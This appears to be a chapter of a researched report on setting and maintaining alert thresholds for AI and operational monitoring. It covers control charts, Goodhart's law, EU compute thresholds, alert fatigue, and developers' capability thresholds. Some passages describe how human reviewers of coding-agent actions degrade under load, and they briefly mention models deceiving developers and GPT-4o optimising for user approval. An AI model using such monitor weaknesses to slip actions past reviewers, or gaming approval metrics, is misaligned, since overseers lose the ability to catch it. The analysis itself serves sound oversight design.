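The cost rule suits decisions about single cases. The retailer's metric is a daily rate, and a rate moves by chance even when nothing has changed. The control chart, which the engineer Walter Shewhart introduced at Bell Telephone Laboratories in the 1920s, sets a limit that chance alone will seldom cross. If p₀ is the normal rate and n the number of cases a day, the usual upper limit is three standard deviations above normal:

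upper limit = p₀ + 3 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n).

With a normal rate of 0.2 percent and 10,000 cases a day, the limit is about 0.33 percent. The service normally sees 20 bad cases a day, and 34 or more would raise an alert. For the retailer, with 217 refunds a day and a normal rate of 0.5 percent, the formula gives 1.9 percent, so its 2 percent threshold was reasonable.

Under the normal approximation, which treats daily counts as following a bell curve, chance pushes a healthy metric over its upper limit on 0.135 percent of days, or about once in two years. An organisation that checks 200 such metrics daily can expect a false alarm about every four days. The true rate is higher because counts of rare events have a longer upper tail than a bell curve. For 10,000 cases at 0.2 percent, an exact calculation gives roughly twice as many false alarms. With the retailer's smaller counts, chance alone would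 produce a breach on about one day in 200.

A lower limit is also useful. In the larger example it is about 0.07 percent, and a day with only five bad cases probably means a log has stopped recording.

Control charts are poor at catching small, lasting rises. If the rate goes from 0.2 to 0.25 percent, the average day has 25 bad cases, and only about one day in twenty reaches 34. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the British statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954, adds up small excesses from day to day:

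Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − μ − k).

Here xₜ is the day's count, μ is the normal count and k is an allowance, usually half the rise that the organisation wants to catch. Low counts bring the sum back towards zero, and the organisation gets an alert when the sum passes a limit h. To catch a rise from 20 to 25 cases a day, it would set k to 2.5 and might set h to five standard deviations, or 22.4.

| Day | Bad cases | Running sum |
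|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 27 | 6.0 |
| 3 | 23 | 6.5 |
| 4 | 26 | 10.0 |
| 5 | 28 | 15.5 |
| 6 | 25 | 18.0 |
| 7 | 24 | 19.5 |
| 8 | 29 | 26.0 |

No day in the table comes near 34, but the sum passes its limit on day 8. On average, this CUSUM takes nine or ten days to catch such a rise, about half as long as the control chart takes, and under the normal approximation it gives a false alarm only about once in four years. The control chart is still better for sudden jumps, because a single day with 40 bad cases would cross the chart's limit but add only 17.5 to the sum. Running both methods together takes almost no effort.

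Both formulas assume that cases are independent, but in a chat service they often aren't. One user can add 30 harmful conversations to the count in an evening, and weekends differ from weekdays. Measuring the spread from past daily figures is safer than relying on the square root. More importantly, these methods only detect change, so they would miss a problem on a service where a steady 5 percent of conversations were harmful. The organisation therefore also needs a fixed limit based on how much harm it will accept.

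Some teams that monitor very large amounts of data give up on thresholds altogether. *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (Joshi, Gormley and colleagues, 2025) describes a team at Carnegie Mellon University that checks up to 5,000,000 data points a day for outbreaks and recording errors. Statistical limits produced tens of thousands of alerts a day and constantly needed resetting. When the team tuned the limits to match what reviewers expected, the alerts tended to find only the kinds of problem reviewers already knew about. On days with few interesting alerts, reviewers could not tell whether little was happening in public health or the thresholds were wrong.

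Joshi and colleagues replaced the alerts with a list that ranked the most surprising data first, and reviewers read down it until the entries no longer seemed worth their time. They report that reviewers worked 54 times faster in a three-month trial. The comparison somewhat favors ranking, because reviewers had already abandoned the old alerts and were searching the data by hand. The team also had only three reviewers. Ranking works well for choosing what to read first, but the top entry looks much the same on a quiet day as on a terrible one, so someone still has to set a threshold score above which a response is required.

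### Conditions that resist counting

Some of the most important conditions are not numerical. Before the Tumbler Ridge attack, OpenAI's rule for reporting to police depended on evidence of "credible and imminent planning", which no formula can calculate from a conversation.

Lawmakers have also had to choose between thresholds that are easy to measure and thresholds that require judgment. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* reports that an earlier version of New York's law on advanced AI tied safety incidents to death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or a billion dollars in damage. The final version adopted California's wording, under which incidents include a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". This wording is harder to apply consistently than a count of deaths or dollars, because honest people may disagree about whether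 an increase in risk is "material".

Organisations can measure that disagreement. Suppose two reviewers separately read the same 1,000 flagged conversations. Each calls 50 of them risky, but they agree on only 30. They gave the same answer 96 percent of the time, which sounds excellent, but almost all of that agreement is about conversations that were obviously harmless. Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

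κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Two people who each picked 5 percent of conversations at random would agree 90.5 percent of the time, so kappa is (0.96 − 0.905)/0.095, or about 0.58, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Seventy conversations worried at least one reviewer, and for 40 of those the outcome would depend on who read them.

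When reviewers grade severity in steps, kappa depends on whether the formula gives partial credit for near misses. For *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a classification of ways to govern AI while it is in use, a second person repeated seven of the ratings. The two raters matched on five and were one step apart on the other two. Kappa was 0.74 with partial credit and 0.53 without it, so a team should choose its formula before it sees the result.

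Written examples of borderline cases usually help more than a longer definition. So does breaking a phrase into things a reviewer can look for, such as a named target, access to a weapon, a date or earlier violence. But a checklist that requires every item will miss people who never type out a full plan, a problem OpenAI's revised criteria tried to fix. The organisation also has to decide what happens when reviewers disagree. If either reviewer can escalate a conversation, 70 go forward, but only 30 do if both must agree. Under the cost rule, a closer look inside the company should need only one worried reviewer because it takes little effort, while a police report might need two.

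### How thresholds expire

A threshold can become unsuitable even if no one changes it. The simplest cause is a change in the people using the system. The stricter chat detector had a precision of 41 percent with 100 harmful conversations a day, but that figure would change with the number of harmful conversations even if the detector worked exactly as well as before. If the number fell to 20 a day, the detector would raise about 14 real alerts and 100 false ones, and its precision would drop to 12 percent. If the number rose to 500, its precision would be 78 percent, but it would miss 150 harmful conversations a day.

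Sometimes a metric moves because the method of recording has changed. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a sharp rise in hospital admissions caused by a new policy on how hospitals record them. The retailer would have a similar problem if its warehouse began scanning returns in weekly batches. The problem would be worse if the assistant started offering store credit, because customers could claim credit for goods they had kept, and the refund metric would appear to improve.

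People also respond to being measured. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down once policymakers use them for control. Goodhart's law is now usually stated more broadly, as the idea that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. If the retailer's developers earn a bonus for keeping the metric under 2 percent, they may fix the assistant, or they may reclassify unmatched refunds as "goodwill payments". OpenAI had a version of this problem with GPT-4o, which it trained partly on users' approval and then relied on that approval to judge. Outsiders can game a metric too, as when a fraudster works out that five bad refunds a day trigger an alert and stops at four.

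Goodhart's law is a reason to keep some measures away from the people whose work they are used to evaluate. Each month, the retailer could audit a random sample of every kind of payment without tying anyone's bonus to the result.

### Training compute, a proxy that is wearing out

The best-documented case of an expiring threshold is in the law. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or FLOP, to train it. These are the basic additions and multiplications that computers perform. A common estimate is

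training compute = 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the model) that are active at once, and D is the number of tokens, or short pieces of text, in the training data. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens takes 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which puts it over the line.

Training compute is used as a proxy for a model's ability. Developers know roughly how much they will use before training starts, and outsiders can check the figure without seeing the model. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) still consider compute the best indicator available before a model is deployed. But they also find that its link to ability has weakened, and they identify pressures both to raise the threshold and to lower it.

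Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. But society adapts to a given level of ability, and regulators can examine only so many models, which are reasons to raise it. A threshold meant to catch every model above a fixed level of ability should therefore fall, while one meant to pick out the 10 or 20 most advanced models should rise. Erben and colleagues recommend the second approach and propose a threshold of 10²⁶ floating-point operations.

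In a list that appears to date from mid-2025, the research group Epoch AI identified 33 public models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and could not rule out another 22. It rated only 9 of its 33 estimates as high-precision, so even with an exact threshold, it is uncertain whether many models exceed it. Raising the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP would help only for a while. From past trends, Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above that level by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The compute used to train notable models has grown four- to five-fold a year, and at that pace it would offset a tenfold increase in the threshold in about eighteen months.

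Advice on thresholds has become outdated just as fast. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (March 2025) described 10²⁶ operations as "above the frontier". Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3, which xAI had released a month earlier, was trained with more than four times that many.

Meanwhile, developers have found ways to add ability after training, such as having models spend more computation on each answer by reasoning at length or making many attempts. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this could make a model trained below the threshold as capable as those above it. At the time of writing, many such techniques stopped helping beyond some point, which limited the effect. The paper suggests a second, lower threshold of perhaps 10²⁴ for models specially trained to use extra computation well. Ansari adds two other routes: connecting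 a model to tools and memory, and compressing it to run on ordinary hardware. Ansari compares three compute-threshold regimes, from the EU, the United States and Britain, and finds that none attaches any duty to computation after training.

Despite these criticisms, both Ansari and *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* would keep compute as a first filter for choosing which models regulators examine. Some errors that would be unacceptable in a final decision are acceptable at this stage, provided somebody can add a model the filter missed. The AI Act allows this by letting the Commission designate models below the compute threshold.

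The Act also allows the number to be updated, but the power to revise a threshold does little when no date or event obliges anyone to use it. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that the number dated from 2023 and that the Commission had not committed to changing it, although experts and EU governments had urged it to.

The same number is now disputed in the United States. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected in November 2026 that a proposed cutoff at 10²⁵ is about 100 times below the leading models and could burden smaller developers. If training compute grows four- to five-fold a year, it increases about 100-fold in three years, so a threshold near the frontier in 2023 would be about that far behind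 by now. The objection is strong if the aim is to regulate only the leaders, but weaker if the aim is to cover a fixed level of ability, because a model trained with 10²⁵ operations today can do more than one trained with the same amount in 2023.

### Resetting a threshold without just silencing it

Erben and colleagues compare three ways to keep a threshold current. A threshold that automatically follows the largest known training run needs no meetings, but it makes planning difficult and misses gains in efficiency. If reviews are scheduled, developers can time their projects around them. Erben and colleagues tentatively prefer continuous assessment by an expert body, which responds fastest but needs permanent staff and can surprise companies. Under all three, a company could disclose information selectively to move the threshold in its favour.

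A single organisation can sensibly set a fixed date for reviewing a threshold and list the changes that would trigger an earlier review. The retailer might check its refund threshold every quarter, and whenever it changes the model, gives the assistant a new tool, opens in a new country or alters how the warehouse records returns.

Checking a threshold requires fresh evidence about both false alarms and misses. Reading closed alerts measures precision but not misses. Random sampling is a slow way to find misses when harm is rare, since 10,000 random conversations from the chat service would contain only one harmful one on average. Reading conversations that scored just below the threshold is much more efficient. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, a conversation is worth flagging when its chance of being harmful is above about 2 percent. The threshold is therefore too high if more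 than 2 percent of the conversations just below it are harmful, and too low if fewer than 2 percent of those just above it are. These estimates will be rough, because even if 10 conversations in a sample of 500 (2 percent) are harmful, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 3.6 percent. This method also can't find harm that the detector scores near zero, so the organisation still needs planted tests and some random sampling.

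Before a new threshold takes effect, staff can replay old data through it to see which known incidents it would have caught. This is the best protection against loosening a threshold just to quiet the alerts. Suppose the head of customer operations is tired of late warehouse scans and proposes raising the refund threshold from 2 to 3 percent. On a day with 217 refunds, it would then take seven unmatched refunds to trigger an alert instead of five. The alerts would nearly stop, which would look like success, but a replay would show that the new threshold misses the fault that justified having a threshold, because the release that accepted "I posted it yesterday" produced only five unmatched refunds. At four bad refunds a day of up to $50 each, the retailer could lose as much as $73,000 a year without an alert.

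She would do better to remove the cause of the false alarms, for instance by waiting two days for scans to arrive before computing the metric. That delays detection but leaves the threshold unchanged. If the replay shows that loosening the threshold is justified, someone other than the person who answers the alerts should approve it, with a written reason and an expiry date. Tightening can be quicker, since the worst result is usually some wasted time.

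Recalibration can also fail gradually. If staff recompute the normal rate from the latest quarter each time, a rate that rises 10 percent a quarter will double in under two years, while staff treat each new level as normal. An attacker can exploit this. Axelsson notes that someone could train a self-adjusting detector to treat illegitimate activity as normal. The retailer can guard against both problems by keeping a second limit that recalibration never moves, such as the maximum weekly loss its managers have agreed to accept.

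## How many alerts can reviewers handle?

Reviewers can keep up with their alerts only while

V × L ≤ C,

where V is the number of items to review in a day, L is the time one item takes at the required depth, and C is the reviewer time available. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, states this condition for patent offices, courts and scientific journals that face a surge of AI-assisted submissions, but it applies to any queue that people have to read.

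The imaginary chat service in the previous section raises 10,094 alerts a day at its sensitive setting and 170 at its strict one. If an alert takes five minutes to review and a reviewer can read for six hours a day, each reviewer can handle 72 alerts a day. The sensitive setting then needs about 141 reviewers on duty, and the strict one needs 3. Because the service runs seven days a week and its staff work five, it would have to employ about 200 people for the sensitive setting and 5 for the strict one. If it kept the sensitive setting with only 3 reviewers on duty, they would have about six seconds for each alert.

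Five minutes is probably too low for the alerts that matter most. Naito divides L into identifying the kind of item, judging it, and responding. A harmless conversation needs no response, but a harmful one might take another 30 minutes for the reviewer to write up a decision and contact someone. At the strict setting, about 70 of the 170 alerts are harmful, so the day's work would grow from 850 minutes to 2,950, and the service would need nine reviewers instead of three. A more precise detector therefore reduces the number of alerts but raises the average time per alert, because a larger share of them need a response.

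A team that can keep up on an average day can still fall behind during a surge. At five minutes an alert, three reviewers can handle 216 a day, comfortably more than the average of 170. But if a news event doubles the alerts for two days, the team falls 248 behind. It can then clear only 46 of the backlog a day, so it needs more than five days to catch up. The team would miss a same-day deadline for answering alerts for most of that week.

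Hiring more reviewers may only delay an overload if the number of alerts keeps growing. Naito proves that if the load grows by a fixed percentage each year and capacity by a fixed amount, the load eventually overtakes capacity, however large the initial margin. At 30 percent growth a year, the strict setting's 170 alerts would pass the three reviewers' limit in about eleven months. A fourth reviewer would delay that by another thirteen months, a fifth by ten more and a sixth by eight more. Naito calls this growth condition an uncalibrated hypothesis about institutions. The 30 percent is only an example, and few organisations know their own L.

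When reviewers have more items than they can handle, they leave some unread or give each one less attention. Naito cites research on patent examiners whose promotions left them fewer hours for each application. They searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less valid on average.

### What people do with too many alerts

The best-known evidence on alert fatigue comes from hospitals and long predates current AI tools. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues, covered 17 papers on the warnings doctors see when they prescribe by computer, for instance when two medicines interact. Clinicians overrode 49 to 96 percent of these warnings.

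Those percentages alone do not measure fatigue. If nine in ten warnings don't apply to the patient, a careful doctor will override nine in ten. Many overrides may be justified, according to the review. To tell good overrides from bad ones, someone has to check whether the alerts were right.

Hauskrecht, Batal and colleagues (2012), in *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting*, tested software that learned from past patients which drugs and laboratory tests doctors usually order for someone in a given condition. It raised an alert when an order, or the lack of one, looked unusual. The study used records of 4,486 heart-surgery patients at a teaching hospital in the Pittsburgh area between 2002 and 2006. A panel of 15 critical-care experts judged 222 of the alerts. They considered 25 to 66 percent correct, depending on the type of order and how unusual it was, with the highest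 share among the most unusual orders.

Hauskrecht and colleagues regard these rates as promising. They are promising compared with one real alert in a hundred, but a third of the best alerts were still false. The experts judged the alerts for a study rather than during a shift, so the result shows what reviewers have to deal with but doesn't measure how well they cope. Hauskrecht and colleagues add that hospitals commonly switch off alert rules that produce too many false alarms, and that staff may ignore the rules that stay on.

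Analysts in security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's networks for attacks, have similar habits. Ndichu and colleagues report that when poor alerts keep arriving, analysts suppress whole classes of alert, skim by severity, or rely too heavily on their software's severity scores. Their survey, completed in 2026, covers 119 records, 87 of them core studies of AI for screening alerts. Only a small share of the core studies used evidence from working security centres, and the survey's evidence that judgement declines during a shift consists largely of analysts' own impressions. It is well established that security analysts have too many alerts, but much less clear how many mistakes this causes.

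The public-health reviewers at Carnegie Mellon University gave up on tens of thousands of daily alerts and went back to searching the data by hand. According to Joshi and colleagues, they chose where to look partly by intuition, such as what they had heard on the news, and missed important events, especially in smaller regions and in data that the screen did not show first. A session usually turned up one or two events, whereas the ranked list that later replaced this method yielded as many as 49. The study dates from 2025, but the alerts came from ordinary statistical limits, not a language model. Although small, the study documents a problem that override rates do not capture. Reviewers who abandon their alerts still choose what to read, and can leave the same places unwatched every day.

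### A simulated reviewer who tires

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, knows of no measurement of how quickly people who approve AI agents' actions become less accurate as alerts pile up. Turan therefore assumes a rate of decline in a June 2026 simulation and works out what would follow.

The simulation uses 125 actions that a coding agent might take, such as deleting files or releasing software, with a deliberate emphasis on hard cases. Turan labelled 42 of them safe, 52 in need of approval and 31 bad enough to block, which makes 83 dangerous actions in all. Fixed rules and a language model gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a threshold ran automatically, and the rest went to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer's chance of stopping a dangerous action at review number ℓ was

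r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)).

Here the capacity C is a number of reviews, not an amount of time. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews. After that, reliability falls by two percentage points with each review, reaching 80 percent at the 35th and 20 percent at the 65th, where it stays.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through if all are escalated |
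|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

When the reviewer has a capacity of 25, escalating 64 percent of the 125 actions sends 80 to the reviewer and lets 45 run unchecked. About 35 of the 83 dangerous actions get through, either because nobody reviewed them or because the reviewer was tired. When all 125 actions go to the reviewer, about 47 dangerous ones get through.

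This is because each extra review makes later ones less reliable. Suppose a reviewer has done more than 25 reviews, and 20 dangerous actions will arrive before reliability reaches its floor. One more review lowers the chance of catching each of those actions by two percentage points, so the expected number caught falls by 0.4. The extra review is worth doing only if the action is more than 40 percent likely to be dangerous, or somewhat more than that if the reviewer might miss the danger.

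But Turan assumed the fatigue and did not measure it. Much of the result follows from the formula. If the dangerous actions were spread evenly through the queue, the formula would let about half of them through at full escalation, whatever software did the scoring. The formula also has no term for rest. If five fresh reviewers took 25 actions each, they would catch every dangerous action according to the formula, and escalating everything would become the best policy. The simulation therefore supports spreading the work across reviewers as much as it supports sending fewer alerts.

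Turan acknowledges that the reviewer is also too accurate at the start, since real people make mistakes even when fresh, and suggests a study with human reviewers to replace the assumed curve. Until someone runs that study, the table supports the idea that an organisation can escalate too much, but 64 percent shouldn't be adopted as a target.

### When fuller review lowers detection

More review can lower detection even if reviewers never tire. Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi (2026), in *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense*, modelled a security centre in September 2026 in which software detects 98.4 percent of attacks and wrongly flags 14.3 percent of harmless events. Analysts review a share p of the alerts, and the software acts on the rest automatically. An analyst confirms 90 percent of the real attacks and mistakenly confirms 5 percent of the false alarms, so

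final detection rate = 0.984 × (0.90p + 1 − p)

final false alarm rate = 0.143 × (0.05p + 1 − p).

| Share of alerts reviewed | Attacks acted on | Harmless events acted on |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 97.1% | 12.6% |
| 25% | 95.9% | 10.9% |
| 100% | 88.5% | 0.7% |

Detection falls because analysts in this model can only remove alerts, so when they wrongly dismiss a real attack, they let through one that the software would have stopped. In Turan's simulation, by contrast, an action that nobody reviews runs. To judge whether more review will help, an organisation therefore first needs to know what its system does with an alert that nobody reads.

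The choice of how much to review depends on both missed attacks and wrongly blocked harmless events. Aljumaily and colleagues conclude that full review is not the best policy for detection, which is true within their model. They assume that 2 percent of events are attacks, or 200 in every 10,000. For every 10,000 events, moving from 12 percent review to full review misses about 17 more attacks but avoids wrongly blocking about 1,166 harmless events, or 68 for each extra miss. Leaving aside analysts' pay, the rule in the previous section favors full review unless missing an attack is more than 68 times as bad as wrongly blocking a harmless event.

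The two formulas don't support Aljumaily and colleagues' further claim that the best share of alerts to review lies between none and all. Both rates change in a straight line as p rises, so for any fixed costs the best share is either 0 or 100 percent. An optimum in between needs something the formulas leave out, such as analyst accuracy that falls with volume, or a rule that sends analysts the most doubtful alerts first. Aljumaily and colleagues list both among the model's limitations. They also describe its inputs as illustrative, and they kept the analysts' accuracy at 90 percent throughout.

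### Ways to reduce the load

Severity tiers let reviewers spend more time on the alerts that could matter most. At its strict setting, the chat service might allow fifteen minutes for each of 20 serious alerts and two minutes for each of the other 150. Reading them all would take 10 hours instead of 14, and two reviewers could do it. However, whoever assigns the tier makes part of the judgement before anyone reads the conversation, and two minutes may be too short to discover that a "minor" alert is serious. Without some protection, tiers become the skimming by severity that Ndichu and colleagues describe. Giving a few low-tier alerts a full reading each day would show how often the two-minute reading misses a serious one.

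Grouping duplicates works well when the alerts have one cause. If a single user sets off 30 alerts in an evening, a reviewer will understand them better together and might need fifteen minutes for the group instead of 150, but one wrong decision then closes all 30. Grouping is also hard to design for less obvious cases. Joshi and colleagues tried batching public-health alerts, usually by the kind of data, and found that it hid important events because they could not know in advance which grouping would be useful. For example, infections usually rise before deaths, so a system that merges alerts for the two may combine unrelated events.

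Hauskrecht and colleagues filtered alerts differently, by waiting for newer patient data. Their software scored each order against the patient's condition before the order and again against the condition at the next daily snapshot, then used the lower score. If an order scored 0.98 at first but 0.40 at the next snapshot because new results explained it, the software would use 0.40 and probably raise no alert. This avoids alerts about orders that new data soon explain, but it delays the remaining alerts by up to a day. The method would suit the retailer's late warehouse scans but would be unacceptable for a threat of violence.

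An alert budget fixes V at a number that reviewers can handle, such as the 216 highest-scoring alerts a day. Each alert within the budget gets five minutes of review, but the budget fails on the worst days. When a news event pushes the total to 340, reviewers leave 124 unread. These have the lowest scores, but if even one in five is real, about 25 harmful conversations get no review on a day when such conversations are unusually common. The service should at least record how many alerts go unread and treat repeated overflows as a threshold breach.

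Naito proposes a cap of this kind for patent offices and similar institutions. They would estimate the work in each submission from countable features, such as its length and number of citations, and make submitters wait once the cap is reached. In a simulation with assumed inputs, the cap postponed overload by a median of three years compared with strengthening supervision alone. Most of the simulated cases lost this advantage if the cap's effect on the load faded within about six years. A budget for alerts about people in danger also needs reviewers on call, because these alerts can't wait the way a patent application usually can.

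Under rotation, a fresh reviewer takes over the queue after a set time or number of reviews. This requires more trained people, and each handover loses context, since a reviewer who has read a user's first three conversations will understand the fourth better than a newcomer. The organisation can measure how long a turn should be. Ndichu and colleagues define the decline in decision quality as accuracy at the start of a shift minus accuracy later in it. If a reviewer catches 18 of 20 planted cases in the first hour and 13 of 20 in the sixth, the decline is 25 percentage points. Twenty cases an hour are too few to measure one person's decline reliably, but results pooled over a team and several weeks would give the curve that Turan had to assume.

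Random audits of unflagged cases add to the load, and they are slow to find rare harms. Suppose the chat service has someone read 20 unflagged conversations a day, which takes 100 minutes. If none of the 1,800 conversations read over 90 days is harmful, the service can be 95 percent confident that no more than about 0.17 percent of the total are harmful. In a service with a million conversations a day, that still allows nearly 1,700 harmful ones, while the strict detector misses 30, so the audit would reveal a detector that didn't work but not one that worked only moderately well.

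Audits are much more efficient for common faults. If an assistant gives wrong delivery dates in 2 percent of conversations, reviewers would find about 36 examples in the same 1,800 readings. Audits can also find problems that no metric covers, and that alone justifies keeping a small audit running.

### An image classifier that reduced reviews

With AI triage, software reads the alerts first and people see only those it passes on. The benefit depends on whether the software can reduce the number of alerts without dropping real cases, and companies seldom publish the figures needed to check this.

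OpenAI provided some in November 2026, when it released a free classifier that helps approved organisations find images of child sexual abuse. Such classifiers look for new material, while older tools compare uploads with digital fingerprints of images that investigators have already identified. OpenAI (2026) also published a model card, a document that describes how a developer built and tested a system. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), OpenAI evaluated the classifier on images that users had uploaded. It estimated that the classifier would flag 48 percent fewer images than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones, so a flagged image would be about twice as likely to show abuse.

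These figures are consistent. For every 1,000 images the old tool sent to reviewers, the new one would send 520. If both sets contain the same number of abusive images, precision rises by a factor of 1/0.52, or about 1.9. The time reviewers spend screening images would fall by nearly half, but the time they spend on confirmed cases would not. The reduction also helps because reviewing large amounts of this material can harm investigators' mental health.

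The result is an estimate by the company that built the classifier, and precision that doubled could have risen from 40 to 80 percent or from 2 to 4 percent. The two tools may also have found different abusive images even if they found the same number, and neither count includes images that both missed. Results from early users varied with what they measured. Reviewers at the company fal confirmed 72 percent of the classifier's high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material, while invideo AI reported that one in four flagged cases led to a ban.

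ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) points to a passage in the model card on why the classifier's precision on a prepared test set can differ greatly from its precision on real traffic. ROOST has an interest in the classifier's success because it built the classifier into one of its free safety tools, but it also notes that the classifier performs worse on images of the youngest children and has not been tested on video. An organisation that adopts the classifier should measure precision on its own uploads before deciding how many reviewers it can do without.

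The classifier's most serious weakness is that it misses a larger share of abusive images tagged as Black than of those tagged as other racial groups. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, report from the card that the main detection signal flagged about 61.3 percent of the abusive images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5 to 90.3 percent for the other groups. At those rates, the classifier would miss about 387 of every 1,000 abusive images tagged as Black, and about 97 to 155 of every 1,000 in each of the other groups.

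Comparing total finds doesn't reveal such a gap, and hiring more reviewers doesn't correct it, because the missed images never reach them. OpenAI would have to lower the threshold, which would bring back some of the false alarms, or improve the classifier's training. Rodriguez and colleagues credit OpenAI for publishing the disparity and expect other classifiers to have similar ones. No other developer in this field has published a model card, so organisations can't tell whether switching to a rival would make the problem better or worse.

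### A queue further down the line

Reducing one team's backlog can increase another's. Anthropic has used its model Claude Mythos Preview to find security flaws in open-source software, which each project's maintainers, often volunteers, have to fix. By 22 May 2026, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws in 281 projects and knew of 97 that maintainers had patched, according to company figures quoted in a post at Openwall (2026), a site for open-source security. The model had found more, but Anthropic had people outside the company check findings before it reported them, which limited the pace of reporting.

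The queue has since grown. Anthropic's public dashboard later listed 5,087 reported flaws, about three times as many as in May. *anthropic glasswing receipts*, a review of Anthropic's public ledger by the security firm VulnCheck five months into the project, counts 202 fixed flaws, about twice as many as in May. On these figures, the share fixed fell from about 6 percent to about 4 percent. The comparison is approximate because the two later counts come from different sources and may be some weeks apart.

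Some of the growth in reports came from skipping outside review. The dashboard shows 37,966 candidate flaws, and outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them, about one in six. Of the 5,087 reports, Anthropic sent 3,225 directly to maintainers, with a warning that these may contain false positives. Direct reporting avoids the shortage of outside reviewers, but maintainers then have to check the reports as well as fix the flaws.

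Even the reviewed reports may be less useful to maintainers than their accuracy suggests. The outside firms confirmed 94.2 percent of the findings they examined, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* explains that this figure includes duplicates and flaws that a project has decided not to fix, which give maintainers nothing new to repair. VulnCheck questioned an earlier figure of 91.4 percent because the ledger contained more withdrawn and duplicate findings than fixed ones. It also cited the experience of Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used program curl. Of five findings reported to curl, three were false, one was an ordinary bug and one was a real vulnerability.

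A low count of fixes was unsurprising at first. eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* pointed out that the usual 90-day period before publication had only just begun, and that some fixes never get a public notice. That explanation weakened after 20 August, when the 90 days had passed for everything reported by 22 May. Even if all 202 fixes in VulnCheck's count were for those first 1,596 reports, the ledger would show fixes for only about 13 percent of them.

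According to eWeek, a serious flaw takes about two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic's teams now consider the severity of the flaw and how many reports a maintainer already has when deciding whom to contact. This protects maintainers' time, but a flaw that Anthropic holds back stays open until somebody else finds it or the maintainer's queue gets shorter.

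## What do AI developers commit to do at capability thresholds?

Developers of the most advanced AI models also set thresholds that apply before release, when there are no customer complaints or alerts to count. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability in a model at which its developer has said it will add safeguards or stop. Companies list their thresholds and promised responses in documents called frontier safety frameworks. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests advanced models, introduced the idea of these frameworks in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have since published one.

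A developer might start with biological weapons and ask what a model would have to do to help a science graduate make one. Its staff then design tests of that ability, such as laboratory questions, or trials in which novices plan an experiment with and without the model. If the results suggest that the model has that ability, the developer must delay release until certain protections are working. These might include software that blocks answers about weapons, and tighter security for the model's weights, the learned numbers that anyone would need to run a copy.

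The retailer's refund loop has the same parts, but it measures real payments every night, while testers measure a dangerous ability a few times a year using artificial tasks. A low score may mean only that the testers failed to bring out the model's full ability. Nobody can calibrate the threshold on past disasters either, because the aim is to act before the first one. Experts therefore weigh several results to judge whether the model has reached the threshold, and two competent panels could disagree.

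Developers have partly dealt with this uncertainty by acting when they cannot rule out that a model has reached a threshold. OpenAI treated its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model with "High" cybersecurity ability, although it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level, according to the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the higher "Critical" level in Astra, a then-unreleased model. It had reached that conclusion the night before, from tests over the previous few days.

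This approach produces more false alarms but fewer misses, and it gets harder to apply as models improve. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. But it wrote that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

### The frameworks in force in December 2026

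Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, has four thresholds. A model reaches the first if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. The second concerns new weapons, on the scale of COVID-19 or worse, that would otherwise require one of a few hundred leading specialists. The third covers AI systems with enough access and independence to carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely, and the fourth covers the automation of research.

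For each threshold, Anthropic lists the safeguards it plans to apply whatever its rivals do and, separately, those it recommends to the whole industry. The two lists can differ greatly. For new biological weapons, Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to more kinds of use. It recommends that the industry adopt security strong enough that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to steal the model, but it does not promise to meet that standard alone.

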